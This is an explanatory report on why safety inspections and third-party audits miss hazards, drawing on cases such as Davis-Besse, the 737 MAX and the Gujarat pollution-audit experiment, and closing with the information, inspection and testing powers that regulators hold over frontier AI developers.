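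American aviation instead makes reporting less risky for the person who reports. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports of near misses and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it, because people were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares a report.

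A pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, even if the FAA learns of it in another way. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and it depends on the pilot's recent record. It gives a pilot who fears a penalty a reason to report quickly. A factory manager who fears one may instead have a reason to wait and hope that nobody finds out.

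This system cannot show how often things go wrong, because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reports about a runway may mean that it has become more dangerous or that more pilots have decided to write in. NASA also does not investigate whether each report is true. A regulator can use the reports to learn about hazards that no official log contains, but it still needs compulsory records, with penalties for hiding events, to measure how common those hazards are.

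Confidential reports are also hard to use as an outside list. Once NASA has removed names and other identifying details, nobody can reliably match a report with an entry in an airline's log. The body that receives the reports could match them before removing the names, but some people might then stop reporting because they fear a match would identify them.

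## Why do inspections miss weaknesses that are there to be found?

At San Bruno, the inspectors never compared the pipe database with the pipe. In other failures, official inquiries found that the regulator or its assessor already had evidence of the weakness, or could have found it by reading or requesting a file. Inspectors at an American nuclear plant saw warning signs but did not understand them. A bank's supervisor learned that the bank had broken a risk limit and did not pursue it. Aviation officials approved a flight-control system without seeing documents on how the manufacturer had made it more powerful. An assessor supported the safety case for a military aircraft without reading the reports it relied on.

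### Warning signs that nobody put together

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through more than six inches of steel in the head that caps the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining remained, less than a third of an inch thick and slightly bulging. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue in the US commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the workers found the cavity by chance while repairing cracks.

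The acid came from the reactor's cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. The water had leaked through cracks in some of the tubes that pass through the vessel head. The corrosion went undetected for at least four years, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had two inspectors based at the plant. The GAO lists four signs that were available to the inspectors.

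| Sign | What the plant's records showed | Why it raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking cooling water | Unexplained leaks rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25 | The limit was 1 gallon a minute |
| Acid in the air coolers | The operator cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, but had seldom needed to before | Cleaning had become routine maintenance |
| Rust in the radiation monitors' filters | NRC inspection reports noted it in 1999 | The NRC thought the operator understood the problem and would fix it |
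| Rust-coloured acid on the vessel head | A report from 2000 contained photographs of it | The inspectors assumed the operator would clean the head before restarting |

Some of these signs had an innocent explanation. In 1998 the leak rate jumped to as much as 0.8 gallons a minute, mostly because of a faulty valve. The operator, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve in 1999, and NRC inspectors concluded that its efforts to reduce the leak had been effective. The leak was still at least two and a half times its rate before the jump, but no more than a quarter of the limit.

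The limit also gave FirstEnergy little reason to trace the leak. The rules allowed up to 1 gallon a minute from unidentified sources, but a known leak from the reactor vessel would have forced the plant to shut down within 36 hours. A cracked tube could therefore leak legally until someone identified it as the source.

An invented example shows how much stronger the signs were as evidence when taken together. Suppose one reactor in 100 has a corroding head and shows every sign, and each sign also appears at a tenth of the 99 healthy reactors for harmless reasons. About ten healthy reactors will show a given sign, so a reactor that shows it has only a 9% chance of being the corroding one. If the signs occur independently at healthy reactors, the chance rises to 50% for a reactor with two signs and 91% for one with three. The real signs were not fully independent, because a faulty valve can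 both raise the leak rate and leave acid in the air coolers. Even so, the signs together deserved more attention than any of them received alone.

Connecting the signs would have required someone who knew about all of them and about boric acid corrosion. The inspectors at the plant knew about the leaks but not what they could mean. One said that even if he had seen the photographs, he would not have thought the condition significant. The regional inspector who oversaw the examination of the vessel head in 2000 was unaware of the NRC's notices on boric acid and corrosion, although the agency sent out only about six such notices a year on all subjects. Regional officials did not routinely tell headquarters about matters they considered unimportant. From the spring of 2000, a new procedure limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, and the leak no longer appeared in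 them.

Better communication might not have been enough. NRC officials told the GAO that the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern, and its earlier conclusions gave it reason to think they weren't. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that in 1993 the industry and the NRC judged it unlikely that undetected leaks would badly corrode a vessel head, because somebody would detect the leak first. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" in the years when the head was probably corroding, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

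False records made the problem worse. FirstEnergy did not finish cleaning the vessel head in 2000, although its work orders and later reports indicated that it had. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC. An inspector could have checked by looking at the head before the restart, but NRC staff said they cannot follow up every issue because so much happens while a reactor is shut for refuelling.

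### A model change that halved the reported risk

In 2012 traders at JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. They worked in the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations conducted the main public inquiry and published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March 2013.

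In January 2012 the office went over its limit on value-at-risk, the daily loss that a trading desk should exceed only rarely. The bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), received notice of the breach and a planned change to the model. At the end of the month, the new model cut the office's value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million. This brought the office back within its limit, although the traders had not made their positions any safer.

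JPMorgan's own investigation later found a spreadsheet error that had probably lowered the figure. The spreadsheet should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rise from 90 to 110, it would give 10% (20/200) instead of 20% (20/100).

The OCC could have seen that something was wrong without finding this error, by asking why the reported risk had halved just after a breach when the positions had not shrunk. The Senate inquiry found that the OCC did not follow up. Between January and April, the bank's Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits more than 330 times. Treasury & Risk's *JP Morgan Misled Regulator, Investors* (2013) quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the bank had a culture in which "risk limit breaches were routinely disregarded". In May, after the losses had become public, the bank went back to the old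 model.

Inspectors at Davis-Besse would have needed specialist knowledge to understand what the rust meant, while the bank's limit breach required no interpretation because the bank had set the limit to show when its risk was too high. The bank's supervisor had the right information but treated the new model as if it had resolved the breach.

### Approving an aircraft without the latest analysis

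Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. Some Boeing employees had authority to approve design changes on the FAA's behalf. The FAA was supposed to concentrate on the parts of the design that were new or especially risky, so what it examined depended heavily on how Boeing described them.

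Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of a system on the previous 737. MCAS was therefore "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general (quoted in American Machinist, *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*). Boeing had also indicated that MCAS would not activate often, so the FAA did not review it in detail (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020).

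During test flights in 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to push the nose down under some conditions, and submitted no certification documents on the change. *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), from the trade news outlet AIN, reports that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change. Key certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, though their decisions depended on this information.

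Boeing had also analysed what would happen if the sensor failed. It rated such a failure as potentially "catastrophic" but accepted it as extremely unlikely, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document, and the rules did not require the company to submit it or the FAA to review it. An FAA engineer could therefore have checked every required document without learning that the analysis existed.

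The Department of Transportation OIG's later report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The report also criticises the FAA's guidance for not adequately covering new technology in an existing type of aircraft.

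### A signature without a reading

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that leaked fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air duct. The design fault that made this possible was decades old.

In the years before the crash, BAE Systems worked on a safety case for the Nimrod under contract to the Ministry of Defence. The safety case should have been a good opportunity to find the fault. But when BAE presented its work as complete in 2004, about 40% of the hazards it had listed were still "open" and roughly another 30% were "unclassified". BAE did not tell the ministry how many hazards it had left unresolved.

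Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the defence technology company serving as the project's independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports. Anyone who read them could have counted the open hazards, even without the engineering knowledge to judge whether fuel could reach a hot duct. The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork to complete, so the ministry could learn almost nothing about the aircraft from the assessor's signature on it.

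### Inspectors who vary with the time of day

Routine inspections can also miss violations, without any unusual lapse. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections in the United States. Inspectors cited fewer violations the more time they had already spent inspecting that day, and also when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. They cited more after visiting a place with many violations or one that had become worse. The previous place had no bearing on how clean the next kitchen was, so the pattern points to changes in the inspectors' strictness.

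The study cannot show that every extra citation was correct, because an inspector who has just left a filthy kitchen may be too harsh on the next one. The researchers think leniency late in the day is the more important error. Either way, a restaurant's score depends partly on the inspector's schedule, so a regulator that ranks restaurants by score will rank some of them wrongly.

Checklists are meant to reduce this kind of variation. They remind a tired inspector to check the refrigerator temperature, and they make visits easier to compare. But a checklist can cover only the problems its writers expected, and a fixed limit can hide a trend, as it did with the leak rate at Davis-Besse. For the 737 MAX, a checklist of certification documents would have been complete even without Boeing's analysis of the sensor.

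Announcing an inspection is a problem when the operator can change the evidence before the inspector arrives. A factory can put guards back on its machines overnight, and American workplace safety law makes it an offence to give unauthorised advance notice of an inspection. Surprise is less useful when inspecting a risk model or an old weld. FirstEnergy could not have repaired a corroded vessel head overnight, and the NRC's inspectors were already at the plant every working day. Notice can even help a technical audit by giving the operator time to assemble data and make the right engineers available.

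Staff shortages matter partly because they lead inspectors to rely on the operator's summary. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that an international panel on the 737 MAX found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the new design. World of Aviation notes that the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees. The inspector general found that the office's engineers struggled to balance certification work with oversight of Boeing's delegated staff.

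Inspectors also depend on the operator's goodwill for access, explanations and introductions to the right people. Treasury & Risk reports that JPMorgan executives once yelled at OCC examiners and called them "stupid". The bank had also limited some of the information it gave the OCC, citing a data breach. When its chief financial officer agreed to resume the reports, the chief executive reportedly "raised his voice in anger". An examiner who expects this response to a simple request may ask only about matters she is sure of, and so fail to ask about a sudden fall in a risk figure that she should question because she cannot yet explain it.

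### What hindsight adds

Investigators start from a disaster and work back to the signs that preceded it. To judge how useful a sign was, they would also need to know how often it appeared at plants that were fine. In the invented example of 100 reactors, an inspector who sees a single sign is usually looking at a safe plant. If she demanded a shutdown each time, she would be wrong ten times out of eleven, but an inquiry would examine only the case where she would have been right.

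The NRC (2004) similarly complained that the GAO's draft report did not give a balanced perspective on the agency's actions. Reports on the 737 MAX also disagree about how much blame the regulator deserves. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, argues that if an aircraft can comply with the rules and crash twice in five months, the system is "fundamentally flawed". Two leading Republicans on the committee say instead, in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), that the FAA followed its process and relied on assumptions that "we now know" need another look. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* points out that the international panel did not require its members to agree, so some of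 its report's conclusions may be those of a minority.

Hindsight is a weaker objection where the regulator fell short of a standard it already had. In August 2001, the NRC asked operators of reactors like Davis-Besse to inspect their vessel heads by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant, then agreed to wait until mid-February, partly because of a risk estimate. The GAO's consultants found that the estimate was too low and came with no analysis of its uncertainty. Even so, it exceeded the level of risk that the NRC generally accepted, which the NRC could have seen without knowing about the cavity.

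The objection does not weaken the Nimrod finding either, because an assessor should read a report before supporting it whether or not the aircraft later crashes. It is harder to say whether a competent inspector in 1999 should have connected rust in an air filter with a hole in the vessel head. The GAO thought that the NRC should have identified the problem, but the GAO's evidence does not show how many undamaged reactors had similar rust.

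A larger problem is that inquiries into disasters leave out the inspections that worked. If an inspector makes a factory repair a boiler and it never explodes, no committee investigates. Case studies of disasters can therefore show how inspections fail, but not how often they fail.

### Workplaces that had fewer injuries after inspections

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) measured the benefits of inspection in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Regulators usually inspect workplaces that have had accidents or complaints, so inspected workplaces may have more injuries than others even if inspections help. But California's workplace safety agency had chosen some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection at random. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for a random inspection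 but did not receive one.

Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The plausible range for the first figure is about 2% to 18%. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales, or drove firms out of business. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the employers' own logs, which avoids part of the record-keeping problem. An inspection can make an employer log more of its injuries, so the logs might have shown a rise even as the workplace became safer.

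This is stronger evidence than any case study that inspections can make people safer. Inspectors could still have missed many hazards, because the researchers measured injuries and not the share of hazards found. The inspections may have worked mainly because inspectors pointed out dangers, or because their visits prompted managers to look for dangers themselves.

The study also could not have detected an effect on rare disasters. If each workplace had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, researchers following 409 workplaces for five years would expect about two disasters. A 10% reduction would prevent 0.2 of them, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

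Repeated visits also help inspectors find common hazards much more than technical ones. If an inspector has a 50% chance of spotting an unguarded saw on each visit, and the visits are independent, her chance of missing it five times in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if she doesn't know that rust in a filter can mean corrosion in the reactor, she will miss the corrosion on the fifth visit for the same reason as on the first. The NRC's inspectors were on site throughout the years when the vessel head was corroding.

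Inspectors and employers also learn what to look for from the hazards they see often. A workplace safety inspector sees many unguarded saws and some of the injuries they cause, while a nuclear inspector may never see a badly corroded vessel head in their career. So an inspection programme can prevent many cuts, falls and broken bones but do little to reduce the chance of a disaster, and a regulator that measures its success by the injury rate will not notice.

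### When more inspectors would help

More staff would help most where inspectors knew what to check but lacked the time. At Davis-Besse, an extra inspector during the refuelling shutdown might have looked at the vessel head after FirstEnergy had supposedly cleaned it. With more specialists, the FAA could have examined more of Boeing's design itself. Food-safety agencies could shorten inspectors' days or, at no cost, schedule the riskiest kitchens first.

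An extra inspector with the same training, however, would probably have interpreted the rust at Davis-Besse as the others did. The NRC needed to show the rust to people who understood corrosion. Its task force made 51 recommendations, and a senior management team endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency trained its inspectors in boric acid corrosion and required more thorough examinations of vessel heads. But the GAO found that the NRC had no plans to improve how it spots early signs of declining safety in general. Inspectors trained after 2002 are more likely to recognise a corroding vessel head, but not necessarily a fault that is unfamiliar to them.

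The FAA needed broader powers to obtain documents, or to use its existing powers more. It could not review an analysis that it did not know about and that Boeing had no duty to submit. Requiring manufacturers to submit every hazard analysis, and every later change to a system the analysis covers, would help more than adding staff to review the documents already required. When the FAA recertified the 737 MAX in 2020, it decided for itself whether the design changes complied with the rules instead of delegating those decisions to Boeing. HSToday reports that the FAA also made Boeing submit a document showing how the proposed changes affected the speed trim system and the safe operation of the aircraft.

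The OCC had the facts about JPMorgan's limit breach, but no rule made them difficult to ignore. A supervisor could require a bank that has just broken a limit to keep reporting under the old model until somebody independent has tested the new one. Under such a rule, JPMorgan would have remained over its limit in February 2012 and had to reduce its positions or justify the new figure. The European Central Bank's limits on unreliable models work in a similar way.

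Incentives are the hardest to change. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing* (2019) reports that the international panel found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. The inspector general concluded that the arrangement did not make them independent enough. Hiring more of these employees would not relieve the pressure. Having the FAA make the decisions itself may not be enough either, if the manufacturer can still influence the evidence. The FAA did make the compliance decisions itself during the recertification, but Senate Commerce Committee staff alleged that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the recertification's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

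## Do third-party auditors report what they find?

Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA came under pressure from their employer. Outside auditors can face similar pressure if the company they check also hires and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired and paid this way falsely reported about 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. A new way of choosing, paying and checking the auditors cut these false reports by about 80%. But it relied on measuring the pollution again, and a risk estimate is much harder to check that way.

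### Why regulators use private auditors

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants, too many for its own staff to measure often. Stein and colleagues compared nine industries and found that private firms did most of the auditing where there were many audits to do, such as those of radio devices and public companies' annual reports. Private firms can also add staff more quickly than a public agency when demand rises.

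The state also saves money if the audited company pays for the audit, but the company then usually chooses the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. They worked with the Gujarat board to create a market where it did not.

### How the old system worked

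In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the study hired a certified private firm, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The team measured air and water pollution and sent its report to the plant and the board. Formal safeguards limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

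Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), they lost in 2010, and the court ordered the board to use the reports instead of letting them gather "dust in the archives".

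### The experiment

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
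- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning the plant. Half of these checks took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on its accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

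To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − college's reading) / standard deviation of the colleges' readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts all the pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. If the standard deviation is 100, an auditor who reports 140 where the college finds 200 scores −0.6, and one who reports 200 where the college finds 140 scores +0.6. Honest errors in both directions therefore tend to cancel out, while a habit of reporting low pulls the average down.

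### Readings just below the limit

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants that had hired their own auditors. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The plants' auditors reported 93% of readings within the limit and 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found that 59% of their own readings were above it.

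| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

If plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would also have bunched just below the limit, and they did not. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have run their filters harder that day. This may explain part of the gap between the auditors' and colleges' readings, but it hardly explains why so many of the auditors' readings fell in one narrow band. Auditors also reported figures just below the limit for some very clean plants, presumably because it was cheaper to make up a figure than to measure.

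The 29% rate of false reports covers all the pollutants. It may not be typical of every auditor in the state, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new system.

### What changed under the new system

The rate of false compliance reports was 23 percentage points lower at plants with an assigned auditor than at plants that hired their own, though some misreporting continued, as the table shows. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it.

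About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for much of the overall difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

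The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on cleaner water, even if the auditor reported honestly.

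The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the study's funder, gives preliminary results. Raising inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no statistically significant fall in pollution. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, so the extra inspections may have had a modest effect that the study was too small to confirm.

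### Which part of the package worked?

All the plants in the new system received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately.

The bonus is the easiest part to study because it began only in the second year. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests auditors became more truthful, though something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that re-measurement also mattered. When the colleges began checking plants that hired their own auditors, audit firms that had just had a client checked reported more accurately at other such plants.

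The data do not separate the effect of random assignment from that of the fixed fee. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. An auditor in the new system earned about 21,000 rupees more per plant, but actually taking the measurements cost an estimated 26,000. Without checks, auditors would have made more money by continuing to invent readings.

Since 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across Gujarat, and the plants pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. The new rules also require checks on auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. It calls the changes "part of those tested", which suggests that the state did not adopt everything in the experiment. If it left out the accuracy bonus, for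 instance, its results could be weaker than the experiment's. They could also weaken over time, since the experiment lasted only two years and the people who re-measure pollution to check the auditors may eventually start colluding with them.

### Factory audits in global supply chains

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers to look for child labour, unpaid wages and fire hazards. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

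*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams with more training in audit skills reported more violations. So did more experienced teams, although each extra year of experience made less difference than the last. A postgraduate degree made no significant difference, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014). The training covered practical skills, such as spotting signs of a manipulated payroll.

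Nobody re-inspected these factories, so a low violation count could mean that the auditors missed violations or that there were fewer to find. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing audits of the same factory and adjusting for how many audits it had already had. Brands, not factories, nearly always decided who paid for the audit, and interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence the decision. The link between payment and leniency is still weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide, but it is consistent with the findings from Gujarat.

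The finding about returning auditors supports rotation, which stops an auditor from getting too friendly with one client. However, Gujarat already limited assignments to three years when auditors were reporting false readings. An audit firm that has to leave one plant still needs another to hire it, and a reputation for leniency helps. Rotation is also expensive where an auditor needs months to understand the client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing.

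### When the state audits for itself

Stein and colleagues compared industries and found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, claims were costly to verify and the evidence was sensitive. Aviation safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants are examples. Both industries also have few companies, which keeps the number of audits manageable. They would allow companies to choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests standardised.

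This rule would have excluded few of Gujarat's plants, since measuring smoke and waste water is a standard procedure, yet their auditors misreported. A standard test makes false reports easier to detect, but only if someone repeats the test. The comparison also describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure which division catches more faults.

A state that does the audits itself has to hire specialists. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices directly, specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in testing for critical risks when the tests need access to a model's inner workings, and that supervised private firms do most governance and security audits. They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public audit staff, but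 call this a rough first approximation.

### How could anyone re-check a judgement about risk?

A college in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. If an auditor accepts an operator's claim that a chemical plant will have a major release once in 10,000 years, nobody can disprove the claim by taking a measurement a few days later. A regulator could instead repeat the calculation, ask a second team for its own judgement, or insert deliberate errors for the auditor to find.

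Repeating the calculation is the cheapest check, but what auditors find depends on how they do it. Running JPMorgan's faulty spreadsheet again would have produced the same wrong figure. Rebuilding the calculation from the written method would probably have exposed the division error, just as the European Central Bank's teams found banks averaging default rates incorrectly. But rebuilding a pipeline model won't expose badly chosen weights, because the rebuilt model will use the same weights and give the same ranking.

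A second team can question the weights. Some evidence for this comes from credit rating, which is also a judgement about risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

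Later downgrades helped to show which team was right. For a rare disaster, the regulator may have no such evidence and know only that two teams disagree. Repeating even a fifth of the ECB's months-long investigations would also cost far more than sending a technician back to a chimney. Auditors who earn a bonus for agreeing with the second team may report what they expect that team to say.

A regulator can test an auditor without knowing the true risk by planting errors for the auditor to find. Duflo and colleagues describe a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Suppose a regulator puts 20 errors into a copy of an operator's files, and the auditor finds 12 of them along with 30 genuine errors. If genuine errors are equally hard to find, the auditor has caught about 60% of those too, so the files contained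 about 50 genuine errors and about 20 remain undetected. This works for errors that somebody can invent, such as a wrong steel grade or a missing test. A regulator cannot plant a hazard that nobody has thought of, so a good score is little evidence of whether the auditor would notice one.

A regulator could use random assignment and fixed fees for audits of risk models straight away, because neither requires re-measurement. But the Gujarat experiment tested them only alongside such checks, and Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the reform to depend on each other, because an unchecked auditor can still take a bribe. Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the study, whereas only a handful of people may be able to judge a specialised model.

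Many of a risk model's inputs can still be measured twice. A regulator could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's pipe-wall readings and tie the auditor's pay to how closely the two sets of readings match. It could then reserve the expensive second teams for the few judgements that most affect the operator's conclusion.

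## What can regulators demand to see from AI developers?

A regulator can repeat an auditor's measurements only if it has access to what the auditor measured. Its access to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depends on where the regulator is. The European Commission can demand further information and test a model itself. California officials receive reports from developers, but the state's main AI safety law gives them no power to check those reports against the developers' own records. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from January 2027.

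### Five powers

An official who wants to check a developer's safety claims could use five legal powers, all of which have parallels in older industries.

1. Receive a document that the law obliges the company to send, as the FAA received Boeing's certification papers.
2. Ask for more. The FAA could have used this power to obtain Boeing's analysis of a failed sensor, which Boeing had no duty to submit.
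3. Enter and inspect. Inspectors in American meat plants can see things that nobody wrote down.
4. Test the product, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did when they measured pollution again.
5. Order a change. The European Central Bank could raise a bank's capital requirement until the bank repaired its model.

The table shows who holds these powers over frontier AI developers in December 2026, and who may hold them later.

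| Law or proposal | Receive | Ask for more | Enter and inspect | Test | Order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Yes | Yes | No express power over models | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53, in force | Yes | No | No | No | No, only fines |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Depends on the regulator's rules | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | Fines; the rest depends on the rules |
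| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes | Private auditor, from 2028 | Private auditor, from 2028 | None listed | Only fines listed |
| US federal FRONTIER Act, draft | Yes | Yes | Licensed private verifier | Licensed private verifier | Yes, in an emergency |
| Australia, government plan | Yes | Undecided | Undecided | Independent evaluators | Undecided |

### The European Union

The AI Act's safety requirements cover companies that have used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. Developers can comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance in another way (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). According to the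 Commission's guidelines, such a company may receive more requests for information and model access because the AI Office will know less about its methods.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let it request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, the office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can request access to it, including the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

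In late August the Commission sent requests for information. This is a natural first step because the AI Act allows a compliance test only when the information gathered is insufficient. However, the developer writes the replies. The European Central Bank's teams also began with a data request, but then worked inside the banks. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models don't give the Commission a comparable power to enter a developer's offices.

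The Code also requires developers to have independent outsiders evaluate each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Kodama and Chen list the resources that evaluators should have, including at least 20 business days with the model before its release and, where the developer can provide them securely, the model's internal signals and a version with few safeguards. Without that version, an evaluator may learn only that the model refuses to help build a weapon, not whether it could help if someone got past the refusal.

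### California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments for it.

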